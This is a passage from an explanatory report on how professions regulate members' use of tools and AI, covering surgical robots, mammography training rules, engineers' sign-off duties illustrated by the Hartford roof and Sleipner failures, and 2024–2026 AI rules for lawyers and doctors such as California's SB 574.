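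Simply comparing certified surgeons with others would also mislead, because the certificate is most common among younger surgeons, who have done fewer operations. Surgical skill is associated with patient outcomes when it is measured by watching surgeons operate. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked surgeons to rate anonymous videos of 20 Michigan colleagues performing keyhole weight-loss surgery. Complications occurred in 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. The lowest-rated surgeons were fully qualified to do the operation.

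### Robots and hospital privileges

Surgical robots raised the same problem again. The surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments inside the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot in 2000. No national rule specifies how much training a surgeon needs to use it. Each hospital sets its own conditions for granting surgeons privileges to use it, commonly the manufacturer's course followed by a small number of supervised operations.

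*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington, shows how few supervised operations a surgeon can do with a new tool before using it alone. In 2008 a surgeon in the state removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a surgical robot. The surgeon was experienced in the open version of the operation but had done only two with the robot, both under supervision, and Taylor's was the first he did alone. The manufacturer advised new users to start with straightforward patients. Taylor was obese and had already had abdominal surgery, which made the operation harder, and he suffered serious complications.

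The court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the robot's risks, because the hospital bought the robot and decided who could use it. Under that ruling, hospitals get better information but still decide how many supervised cases to require. A hospital that has paid for an expensive robot has a reason to get its surgeons using it quickly.

Trials show that structured practice improves skill with surgical robots. Satava and colleagues (2020) found that surgeons and trainees who completed the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery course did better than a control group on a model made of poultry tissue. Like most such trials, theirs did not track patient outcomes.

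### Eight hours for each new kind of mammogram

Breast imaging has the most specific rule, and it applies nationwide. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a clinic needs a federal certificate to perform mammograms, and its doctors must meet the conditions in 21 CFR 900.12, an FDA regulation. A doctor new to the work must complete 60 hours of education and read 240 examinations under direct supervision, and must then read 960 every two years to remain qualified.

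The regulation requires doctors to have at least eight hours of training in each type of mammography not covered in their original training before they read its images alone. Radiologists needed eight hours when clinics moved from film to digital images, and eight more for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many thin slices. Inspectors check the training records, and a clinic that lets an untrained doctor read images risks its certificate. Doctors take no test after the eight hours, but the training, unlike Florida's three hours, covers the machine they are about to use.

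Some evidence suggests that teaching can improve how well radiologists read mammograms. Linver and colleagues (1992) followed New Mexico radiologists who attended intensive courses lasting three or four days. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80% to 87%. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from real patients, but the study had no comparison group, and the radiologists were also gaining experience as screening expanded.

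There is less evidence for the eight-hour training rule itself. Miglioretti and colleagues (2019) followed about a hundred American radiologists as they moved to tomosynthesis. The share of women the radiologists called back for further tests fell by about one percentage point, and they found as many cancers as before, with no sign of a dangerous early period like the one in gallbladder surgery. The training may have helped, but clearer images could produce the same result. Because every radiologist had to take the training, there was no untrained group to compare them with.

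The regulation also requires each clinic to follow up its positive mammograms, find out what the biopsies showed, and review the results for each doctor at least once a year. Radiologists therefore learn how often their suspicions were right, and this kind of feedback was associated with better results in the Cochrane trials. The lawyers' rules require no such follow-up. A Florida lawyer who takes three hours of technology training gets a certificate of attendance but no information about whether the next search missed anything.

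## How are engineers held responsible for what their software produces?

Engineering regulators seldom require a course or test before an engineer uses a particular program. They hold one named engineer responsible for the finished design, including whatever the software contributed, and some also prescribe how engineers must check it. Structural engineers were relying on computer analysis by the early 1970s, so their profession has a longer record of serious software-related mistakes than law does.

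### What the seal certifies

A licensed engineer signs final drawings, calculations and reports and stamps them with a seal bearing their name and license number. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary body, the signature and seal indicate that the engineer takes personal and professional responsibility for the contents. They don't guarantee a faultless design.

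Engineers may seal only work for which they were in responsible charge. NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* (2017) defines this as active engagement "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who do. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not count.

A finished drawing leaves out much of what matters. It shows the size of a steel bar, but usually not the loads the designer assumed or how the computer model represented the joints. Someone who reviews only the finished drawing can notice a missing dimension, but may never learn that the model treated a bar as braced when nothing braced it.

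State rules turn this idea into law. North Carolina's rule, 21 NCAC 56.0701, binds every engineer and engineering firm in the state. Under its current wording, according to Tripp (2024) in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, engineers must have and use the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, know its scope and limitations, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility. They must also keep records, because they bear the burden of proving that they met these duties. The board can therefore discipline an engineer who cannot show any involvement in a design, without having to prove that the design was unsafe.

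Other states test for the same thing in different ways. The New Jersey Administrative Code treats a "limited, cursory, or perfunctory review" in place of real direction as a failure to supervise. The California Code of Regulations requires the signer to be able to answer detailed questions from a fully competent engineer in the same branch. This test works equally well whether a junior colleague or a program did the calculations. An engineer who accepted a computer's answer without understanding it would probably fail.

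The North Carolina Administrative Code applies the four duties to engineers "delegating tasks to others", which suggests the drafters had people in mind. Tripp also reprints ten questions that a former board member wrote as a test of responsible charge. One is whether the engineer knows the capabilities and methods of the individuals doing the work, which is also a good question to ask about a program.

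### Two ethics rulings on design software

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on real and hypothetical cases to guide engineers, but state licensing boards don't have to follow them. The board first considered computerized design in 1990, in Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*. One engineer had sealed documents he prepared with a computer-aided drafting and design (CADD) system, and another had sealed documents that people under his direction prepared with one. The board found both ethical, as long as the engineers had checked the plans "in some detail".

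The board regarded earlier drafting programs as just a better way to draw, but thought that CADD required assurance that engineers were proficient with it and understood its limitations. It warned that engineers might adopt solutions they did not fully understand because the system had worked well before, and so use it as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The board also named artificial intelligence as the technology that would come next.

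Case 90-6 also relaxed an earlier ruling. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans without reviewing them in detail, because the firm had too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical, and read the code's phrase "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have to do all the work personally. Many engineers objected that nobody practiced that way. In 1990 the board agreed, reasoning that the code must reflect prevailing practice and not impose an impossible standard. Learned Hand took the opposite view of custom in the tugboat radio case. The board's compromise is workable, but "some detail" gives little guidance to an engineer with thousands of pages of computer output.

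In Case 98-3, published as NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), a chemical engineer with no experience of facilities design ordered a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project, even a highway, as easy as clicking a mouse. He then began offering design and construction services. The board found this unethical. It compared the disc to a mail-order diploma, with which the engineer was in effect "self-certifying" his competence, and wrote that technology must never replace engineering judgment.

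Together, the two rulings require engineers to be competent in both the tool and the subject. They are more concrete than the lawyers' Comment 8. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board later relied on both rulings to find that an engineer who gave AI-generated plans only a cursory review had not kept responsible charge.

### Rules that mention software

Since January 1993, a one-sentence rule in the Florida Administrative Code, *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), has made engineers responsible for the results generated by any software or hardware they use to provide engineering services. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers has amended dozens of other rules since May 2024, but its *Recent Updates to Florida Engineering Rules*, which runs to October 2026, does not list this one. Like other sign-off duties, the rule does not help engineers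 find mistakes.

A companion provision of the Florida Administrative Code (1993) covers engineers who design part of a project on another engineer's behalf. They may submit computer printouts in place of manual calculations only if they include enough of the design assumptions, inputs and outputs for someone to evaluate the results, and they must seal that information. This makes it possible for a second person to check the work, but the rule doesn't require a check.

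Ontario gives more advice than Florida's one sentence, but its advice has less force because it is guidance on good practice. Professional Engineers Ontario's *Software/Computers* page still lists a 2011 guideline, *Professional Engineers Using Software-Based Engineering Tools*. The regulator's general position is that engineers must verify that software results are accurate and acceptable. If no qualified person has verified a program's performance, engineers should run suitable tests themselves.

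British Columbia has the most detailed duties, and its bylaws make them binding. Engineers there must follow written procedures for checking their work, including "software outputs". Most structural designs also need an independent review before construction. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, the provincial regulator, explains both duties in its *Guide to the Standard for Documented Checks of Engineering and Geoscience Work* (2023) and *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of Structural Designs* (2023).

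| | Documented check | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All the work, including input data, calculations and software outputs | The concept and stability of a structure, with calculations for a sample of its parts |
| Who does it | Any suitably qualified person, sometimes the designer | An experienced engineer who took no part in the design |
| When | During the work and before anyone else receives it | Before construction begins |
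| Main weakness | A designer who checks alone may repeat the same mistake | The reviewer does not recalculate everything |

For software, the regulator recommends periodically running the program on a problem with a known answer, such as a textbook exercise or a past job, or comparing its result with a hand calculation. The engineer should log who did this, when, and what needed correcting. Designers may not rely only on their own checks if the work is complex or uses innovative methods, or if an error would be too likely or too serious. Neither a tight budget nor the expectation that a client or city will look at the design later is an excuse for inadequate checking.

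Before the detailed design of a structure begins, the engineer must assess the risks in writing and decide who will review the design. A colleague can review a familiar type of structure, but an unusual one generally needs a reviewer from another firm, because colleagues tend to share past projects and ways of solving problems. Engineers who work alone always need an outside reviewer. Many conventional wood-frame houses are exempt.

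### The Hartford roof

A space frame, a deep three-dimensional grid of steel bars, held up the 300-by-360-foot roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut. Engineers designed the roof around 1970 using a computer, which let them use less steel. Early on January 18, 1978, after a night of snow and freezing rain, the roof fell onto the arena floor. About 5,000 people had left a basketball game there a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

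The city's investigators traced the collapse to bars in the top layer of the grid, which the weight of the roof squeezed from both ends. A slender bar squeezed this way fails by buckling, or bowing sideways, and the load it can bear falls with the square of its unsupported length. The engineers had assumed that bracing held the 30-foot bars at their midpoints, making each one effectively 15 feet long. But along the edges of the roof, the bracing did not stop the bars from bowing outward. A bar that could carry 100 tons with a brace at its midpoint could carry only about 25 without one.

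The investigators calculated that the worst edge bars were overloaded by 852%. The engineers had also underestimated the roof's own weight by about a fifth. As bars gave way, their load shifted to neighboring bars, so the roof stood for about five years while it slowly failed. Other investigators blamed twisting of the bars or a faulty weld near the scoreboard, so the exact trigger remains in dispute.

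A simple check would have exposed the bracing error. An engineer could have taken one edge bar from the drawings, asked what stopped it from moving sideways at its midpoint, and worked out its buckling load by hand. The engineers also had a physical test of their analysis. When the contractor lifted the frame into place, it sagged about twice as much as the computer had predicted. The engineers put the difference down to simplifying assumptions in their analysis and let the work go on.

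### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was designed as a North Sea gas platform that would stand on a cluster of hollow concrete cells. On August 23, 1991, its builders were lowering the concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, to test it before attaching the deck. A cell wall cracked, water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank in about eighteen minutes. Everyone on board escaped. The total economic loss was about $700 million.

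The designers had used finite-element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into many small blocks and calculates how force passes from one to the next. The wall failed beside a small triangular space between the round cells, which was open to the sea and so full of water under pressure. The model's blocks there were too coarse and badly shaped, and the program underestimated the shear force, the force tending to slice through the wall near its ends, by about 47%. The designers then put too little steel in the wall, and some of the bars were too short to be effective.

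A basic statics check would have shown that something was wrong. Suppose a wall spans four meters between its supports and holds back 65 meters of water, roughly the depth at which the real wall failed. The pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square meter, so a strip of wall one meter high carries 2,600 kilonewtons, and each end must resist 1,300. A model that underestimated this force by 47% would give about 690. The forces at the two ends would then add up to only about half the force of the water, when they must equal it. These dimensions are simplified, but an engineer could have done the calculation in a few minutes.

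A finer grid of blocks would also have revealed the error. A more careful computer analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 meters. Rerunning the original model would have produced the same wrong number, however many people did it. According to Collins and colleagues (1997), the builders designed the replacement largely by hand because they could not wait for new computer results, and the replacement was successful.

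In both cases the program seems to have done what its users asked, and it would probably have solved a textbook problem correctly. The validation that British Columbia recommends would therefore have missed both errors if the engineer had tested the program on a textbook problem, but would have caught them if the engineer had checked the actual design against a hand calculation. A good independent reviewer would probably have caught the Hartford error, because reviewers must examine stability. At Sleipner, catching the error would have depended on whether the reviewer's sample included the wall that failed.

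### What regulators punish

Danbrook One, a rental apartment building in Langford, British Columbia, led to an unusually direct case of an engineer being disciplined over his use of design software. Brian McClure, the engineer of record, was responsible for the building's design. His colleague Theodore Sorensen did engineering work on its core and earthquake resistance with ETABS, a widely used program for analyzing buildings. In a *Consent Order* (2022) with Engineers and Geoscientists BC, Sorensen accepted that he had failed to check that work manually and had let McClure act as engineer of record while knowing that McClure lacked the training and ability for the role.

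McClure's consent order cited a lack of regular documented checks and of independent review before construction. One person ran the software, and another, who did not understand the work, took responsibility for the building, an arrangement that responsible charge exists to prevent.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Danbrook One* (2022) reports that the regulator was already investigating McClure when it told the city about its concerns. The city commissioned its own review and revoked the building's occupancy permit in December 2019, after people had moved in. Both engineers lost their registration in 2022. Oak Bay News' *Engineer behind troubled Langford apartment building fined stripped of licence* reports that McClure also paid a $25,000 fine, then the legal maximum, and $32,000 in costs. The rules gave the regulator clear grounds to punish the engineers but had not prevented the tower's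 construction.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC disciplined a third engineer, Mr. Tran, who took responsibility for repairing the building. He did not tell the city that his repairs dealt only with problems listed in another firm's report. That report warned that it was not a comprehensive review and recommended that one be done.

Most engineering discipline is less visible, and it is rare. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026) counts 164 cases at North Carolina's board in the 2025 fiscal year, 29% of which concerned professional engineers. That is about 48 cases among some 34,000 engineers, or one for every 700. The state's medical board opened about one case for every 17 licensees in 2025. The gap is weak evidence that engineers are more competent than doctors, because patients usually know when treatment has gone badly, while a building's occupants almost never see the engineer's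 calculations.

Members of the public brought 47% of the North Carolina engineering cases, other engineers 21% and building inspectors 5%. Evans doesn't separate out cases about sealing unreviewed work or about software. He also reports a national rise in forged seals, which sign-off duties don't prevent. The forgers are often freelancers who advertise online and use real engineers' license numbers.

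### What confidential reports can add

The threat of discipline discourages engineers from admitting mistakes, so the profession has a separate, confidential way to learn from them. In Britain, a scheme now called CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) has collected safety concerns from engineers since 2005, and it has an American counterpart. CROSS staff remove names and other identifying details, expert reviewers add comments, and the scheme publishes the result. Engineers can report near misses that a disciplinary board would never hear about, such as a computer error that a colleague caught just before construction.

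The reports are good for finding out what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many engineers saw something similar and did not report it. A rise in reports could mean more errors or more trust in the scheme.

No controlled study seems to have tested whether responsible charge, or any of the software rules, makes structures safer. Such a study would be hard to do because collapses are rare and engineers build in a margin of safety that hides most errors. If a beam can carry 1.7 times its expected load, a 20% mistake leaves it standing with a smaller margin, and no one notices. Sign-off duties have also applied to nearly every public project for decades, so there is no obvious comparison group. British Columbia might offer one, since its regulator first published its guides on checking and review in 2012. A researcher could compare errors in designs there with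 those in a neighboring province. Experts would have to recheck old designs in both places, because counting collapses would reveal almost nothing.

The nearest evidence comes from studies of past failures. In 1976 Matousek and Schneider, at the technical university in Zurich, analyzed about 800 cases of structural damage and accidents. They judged that the next person in the process could have caught about a third of the errors by reading the documents carefully, and that additional checks could have caught more than half. They made these judgments in hindsight, when errors are much easier to see, and the sample contains only errors that got past whatever checks existed. The findings still suggest that many errors were visible to someone other than the person who made them.

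### The signer or a second checker?

The argument for relying on the engineer who signs a design is that one person knows all of it and can lose a license over it. When the work is divided, there may be no such person. A State of Minnesota article describes a building whose engineer of record took responsibility only up to the tops of the footings and piers that supported its precast concrete frame, while the frame's engineer took responsibility for the individual pieces. A review found that no one was in responsible charge of the whole structure, and the parties quickly fixed the problem.

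But engineers who sign a design have difficulty finding their own wrong assumptions. The Hartford engineers had good reason to want a safe roof, yet they explained away a sag twice what they had predicted. It is not clear that a harsher penalty would have helped, because they did not think they were taking a risk.

A second checker can see what the designer missed, provided that the checker is independent and does some fresh calculation. Not every design gets such a review. John Bryson, the designer of a high-rise in Surrey, British Columbia, admitted that his design did not meet the building code for wind and earthquakes and that he had failed to ensure an appropriate independent review. According to the Cloverdale Reporter's *Surrey highrise tower fails to meet building code standards*, he had adopted some of the less demanding requirements of a newer national code without its more demanding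 ones. The regulator had already given his partner a one-month suspension and a $10,000 fine over the independent review of a Surrey high-rise, though CTV News, in *Engineer stripped of licence*, could not establish whether it was the same building.

The engineer who signs a design may also take less care if they expect someone else to review it. British Columbia tries to prevent this by holding the engineer of record fully responsible and forbidding engineers to check less because they expect a review. The reviewer is separately responsible for the review. The City of Maple Ridge's *Independent Review Assurance of Structural Design Concept* (2025) is a form on which the reviewer personally vouches for having reviewed the drawings, specifications and independent calculations.

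Britain goes further for its most complex highway bridges and other road structures, requiring a team from a separate organization to make its own analysis instead of reading through the designer's. This kind of check is the most likely to have caught the error at Sleipner, because a second team building its own model would have been unlikely to make the same mistake with the same wall. It is also expensive, since the client pays for much of the analysis twice. For an ordinary building, a signer who does a few hand calculations and a reviewer who recalculates some parts of their own choosing would probably catch most of the dangerous errors at a much lower cost.

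## What do the professions now require of members who use AI?

As of December 2026, the professions' AI rules range from nonbinding advice to a California statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Nearly all the rules hold practitioners responsible for work that AI helped produce, as engineers' sign-off duties already did. Lawyers' regulators have gone furthest in requiring specific checks, while doctors and engineers are mostly held responsible for the result. The European Union puts its duties on employers.

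| Rule | Force | Main form of duty |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association opinion on generative AI (2024) | Advice | Awareness of the specific tool, plus verification |
| Colorado's notes to its lawyer conduct rules (2026) | Guide to binding rules | Awareness and sign-off |
| Florida's rule on court filings (2026) | Binding | Verification |
| California's SB 574 (from 2027) | Binding | Verification |
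| Federation of State Medical Boards position (2024) | Advice to state boards | Sign-off |
| Texas law on AI in diagnosis (2025) | Binding | Verification |
| Joint Commission guidance for hospitals (2025) | Voluntary | Training |
| National Society of Professional Engineers Case 24-2 | Advice | Sign-off and verification |
| EU duty on AI literacy (2025) | Binding on employers | Training |

### The American Bar Association's advice

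On July 29, 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, software that produces text or images in response to a request. Comment 8 refers only to "relevant technology", but the committee wrote that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool they use can and cannot do. They don't have to become experts and can rely on someone else's expertise.

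How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The committee gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. The lawyer need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the originals and found them accurate. Like sampling the documents that a search left behind, this test is weak if the sample is small. Suppose the lawyer checks 50 of 1,000 summaries and finds no errors. The true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, or about 60 faulty summaries.

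The committee said lawyers must always check the citations in court filings and correct any errors. It also advised them to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and said a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the time they spend, including time checking the output.

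### Colorado writes AI into its conduct rules

On January 8, 2026, Colorado became the first state to adopt AI-specific amendments to its conduct rules for lawyers, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). The drafters kept the new text general to avoid amending the rules again each time the technology changed.

A new paragraph in the introduction warns that lawyers who use technology, directly or indirectly, "may be held accountable" if doing so results in a violation of the rules. The state also replaced its own version of Comment 8 with nearly the ABA's wording. A new Comment 9 lists ten rules that AI use can affect, including those on fees, confidentiality, supervision and bias. It adds that relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment.

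None of this requires a lawyer to make any specific check. The article, written by three people who worked on the amendments, calls them "modest and neutral". A Colorado lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing would break the older rules on candor and meritorious claims, just as in 2025. The amendments make the lawyer's responsibility harder to overlook, which was also the stated purpose of Comment 8 in 2012.

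Other states soon followed with their own amendments. A mid-2026 committee agenda from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) lists reports on AI-related changes to other states' ethics rules and on proposed changes to the ABA's Model Rules. A New York City Bar Association committee has also called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

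### Three states' rules on citations

Courts and legislatures have written narrower duties for documents filed in court. The three best developed come from Florida, California and New York.

The Supreme Court of Florida amended its rule on signatures on May 28, 2026, on its own initiative and without first publishing the change for comment. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The amendment, which took effect on June 15, does not mention AI and applies to both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Judges can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

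The court mainly wanted to replace differing local orders, some of which required lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they had checked its output. In a related order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) wrote that the amendment made those requirements unnecessary.

California's legislature acted next. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis of the bill, cites a "steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on AI's mistakes. The Senate had already passed the bill 39–0, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), creates two sets of duties.

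The first applies to lawyers who use generative AI in any legal work. They may not delegate the practice of law to it. They may enter confidential information into a system only if access is limited to themselves and people they have authorized who must keep the information confidential. They must take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output and correct errors in anything they use. They must tell the court when they have used AI in a document they submit.

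The second concerns citations. A paper filed in any California court may not contain a citation that a lawyer responsible for the paper "has not personally verified". Carolino (2026), *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, quotes the law firm Holland & Knight as saying that this covers every citation, whether it came from AI, a junior colleague, a research service or an old brief. The rule's wording supports that reading, since it bans unverified citations in general and mentions those from AI only as an example.

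CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The legislature dropped "read", which leaves some room for argument. A lawyer could run a citation checker, see that every case exists, and claim to have verified the citations without opening a single case. Holland & Knight suggests that reasonable verification of AI output may also mean confirming that the case is still good law and supports the point, which would be hard to do without reading at least part of it. The legislature also dropped a proposal to make judges disclose their own reliance on AI.

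Since June 1, the New York State Unified Court System's policy has been that courts should neither prohibit the use of AI to prepare court papers nor require people to disclose it (*Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). Any court that wants a rule can adopt a model attached to the order. Under the model, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review the paper carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the paper certifies that the review took place.

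| | Florida | California | New York's model rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | June 15, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Only where a court adopts it |
| What the signer must do | Vouch that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Personally verify every citation | Review the paper and ensure that nothing in it is fabricated |
| Applies without AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers people without a lawyer | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
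| Must disclose AI use to the court | No | Yes | No |

The Florida and California rules can produce opposite results. A lawyer who files ten citations without checking them, all of which happen to be correct, has broken California's rule but not Florida's. A lawyer who looks up all ten but misreads a page and cites one incorrectly has probably complied with California's rule, but in Florida has signed a false representation. Florida's rule applies the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge" to the promise that there are good grounds for the document, but not to the citations.

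Florida's version is easier to enforce because a judge can look up a case but can't easily find out whether the lawyer checked it. California's version better describes what a careful lawyer should do, and it is fairer to someone who checked and made an honest mistake. The difference may be small in practice, because a judge who finds an invented case in California will conclude, almost certainly correctly, that nobody verified it.

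California's citation rule is in the section of the state's civil procedure code that covers signatures. That section gives the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper before the court imposes sanctions, and it does not apply to discovery requests and responses. Neither limit applies to the separate duty to take reasonable steps to verify AI output, because that duty is in the code that governs lawyers' licenses.

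The three states disagree most about disclosure. Under New York's reasoning, the same duties apply to a paper however its author wrote it, so the court doesn't need to know whether the author used AI. California's lawmakers evidently thought judges should know. But their definition of generative AI is broad, and many ordinary research and drafting programs now include AI. Judges will learn little from disclosures if most filings carry one, and lawyers may start adding one to every filing as a precaution.

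All three rules also leave out much of what can go wrong in a brief written with AI. Citing a real case that does not support the argument is clearly a problem under California's requirement to verify accuracy, but it is less clear whether the case would count as inaccurately cited under Florida's rule. None of the citation rules covers a weak argument or a helpful case that the software failed to find.

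### California's proposed notes

While the legislature was working on SB 574, the state's bar was revising its conduct rules. The California Supreme Court started the process in August 2025 by directing the bar to consider adding the bar's 2023 AI guidance to the comments on the rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would change the comments on six rules, which cover competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, candor to courts, and the supervision of lawyers and of other staff.

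The first draft of the competence note would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" of a technology they used. LawNext's headline, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), was a fair summary. Read literally, the note would have applied to a spreadsheet total or a list of search results, and it would have ruled out testing samples, which the ABA's committee allowed.

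The State Bar of California's ethics committee revised three of the six notes after public comments closed on May 4. The bar published the new versions in June.

| Note | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Review and verify any output | Use judgment on all aspects, including inputs; verify citations |
| Communication | Inform clients when technology poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Consider whether the use of technology calls for telling the client |
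| Confidentiality | Avoid exposing information where this creates a material risk of misuse | Avoid exposing it where this creates a substantial risk, judged by listed factors |

Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the competence requirement as broader than before. It now covers a lawyer's judgment about what to put into the tool. But the duty to verify is much narrower, because it used to cover any output and now covers only citations of legal authority, including those a lawyer sends to clients and opponents.

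The new confidentiality note is more useful than the old one because it lists what lawyers should consider: whether the system keeps data or uses it for training, how secure it is, and whether unauthorized people could see the information. Lawyers can put those questions to a software company, whereas "material risk" on its own gives them little to ask.

The proposal is still not final. According to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page, a further comment period runs until January 12, 2027, so SB 574 will take effect first. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) points out that the amendments would change only the comments to the rules. Any change to the rules needs the California Supreme Court's approval.

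Mohebbi and Brewer's memo accompanied new guidance for lawyers that the bar's trustees approved in May 2026. It divides competence into two parts. Before using an AI system, lawyers must develop a reasonable understanding of its abilities, data sources, limits and risks. They must then review, verify and correct any output they use. They should also reassess the system periodically, because an update can change how it behaves. The older rules have no real equivalent of this reassessment. Florida's three hours of technology training and Massachusetts' proof of proficiency with electronic records are both based on the assumption that a practitioner who has learned a tool will go on understanding it.

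California lawyers will have three overlapping instructions on checking AI outputs. Under the guidance, they should review all the outputs they use. The statute, the only one of the three that is binding in its own right, requires them to take reasonable steps to verify outputs and to personally verify citations in court papers. The proposed notes focus on citations.

### Other questions for lawyers

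The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on October 31, has separate guidelines on competence, the verification of AI-assisted work, client consent, court submissions and the supervision of automated systems. It also covers matters that most states have not addressed, such as AI recordings of conversations and conflicts of interest. The association is voluntary, so the guidelines do not bind New York lawyers, though a disciplinary committee could consult them.

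The New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. That is fair to clients, but a lawyer who bills by the hour loses income by using AI and can recover some of it by checking the output thoroughly. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee has an incentive to check less, because time spent checking reduces the profit.

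In May 2026, the Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) invited views on whether competence and diligence require lawyers to spot misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court about them. The proposal also discusses when lawyers must report an opponent who failed to check AI output. A duty to spot misstatements would make every opponent a second checker with a strong motive to find errors, but clients would have to pay for checking work that the other side should have checked.

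Bar associations have also started to write about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports on the most recent proposal.

No state seems to require lawyers to use AI yet. The ABA's committee thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually need it to do some tasks competently. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* guidance goes further and predicts that AI will "evolve into an actual standard of basic competence", though Alabama is one of the ten states that have never adopted Comment 8. A formal mandate is probably less likely than a court deciding that a reasonable lawyer would have used a cheap and reliable tool, much as Learned Hand decided that tugboats should have carried radios. A client could make that argument if, for example, AI would have found a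 decisive document among a million that nobody had time to read.

### Doctors answer for the decision

Medical regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a policy on AI in clinical practice, which advises the boards that license doctors but does not bind them. Under the policy, doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations. They should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting a recommendation. Following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

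That last provision resembles California's rule on citations, because a doctor can breach it without causing any harm. It is harder to enforce, because a judge can check whether a cited case exists, but a medical board would have to reconstruct a doctor's reasoning from the notes, which AI may also have written.

The American Medical Association, a voluntary body, is more concerned with who should be liable for harm. Its principles, first published in November 2023, place liability on whoever is best able to know and reduce the risk, which may be the developer. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use an AI system and so prevents them from reducing the risk, the association wants the hospital or insurer to be liable. Lawyers' groups have said much less about this, perhaps because most lawyers choose their own tools or work for the firm that does.

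Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors directly, applies its general standards, *Good medical practice*, to their use of AI. The current edition, in effect since January 2024, requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence. A doctor who relies on AI remains responsible for the decision, as with any other source of advice. The standards combine a sign-off duty with a general duty of competence, but they don't require any particular check.

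American state laws are more specific. Since September 1, 2025, the Texas law SB 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis as long as they act within the scope of their license and review all records the AI creates. The review must meet the state medical board's standards for medical records. Doctors must also disclose their use of AI to patients. Civil penalties start at $5,000 for a negligent violation. A second Texas law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires providers to disclose AI use in treatment no later than the day of the service, except in an emergency.

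A California law known as AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a notice saying so and explain how to reach a person. They can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The design is attractive because it gives clinics a reason to check messages without forcing them to, but nobody can tell from a message without a notice whether the review was careful.

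A companion California law, SB 1120, lets health insurers use software to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may deny care as medically unnecessary. Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025. Therapists there may not let AI conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces.

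Doctors' checks also matter to federal regulation of software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, so more programs can now reach doctors without the agency reviewing them first. This makes the doctor's own review more important.

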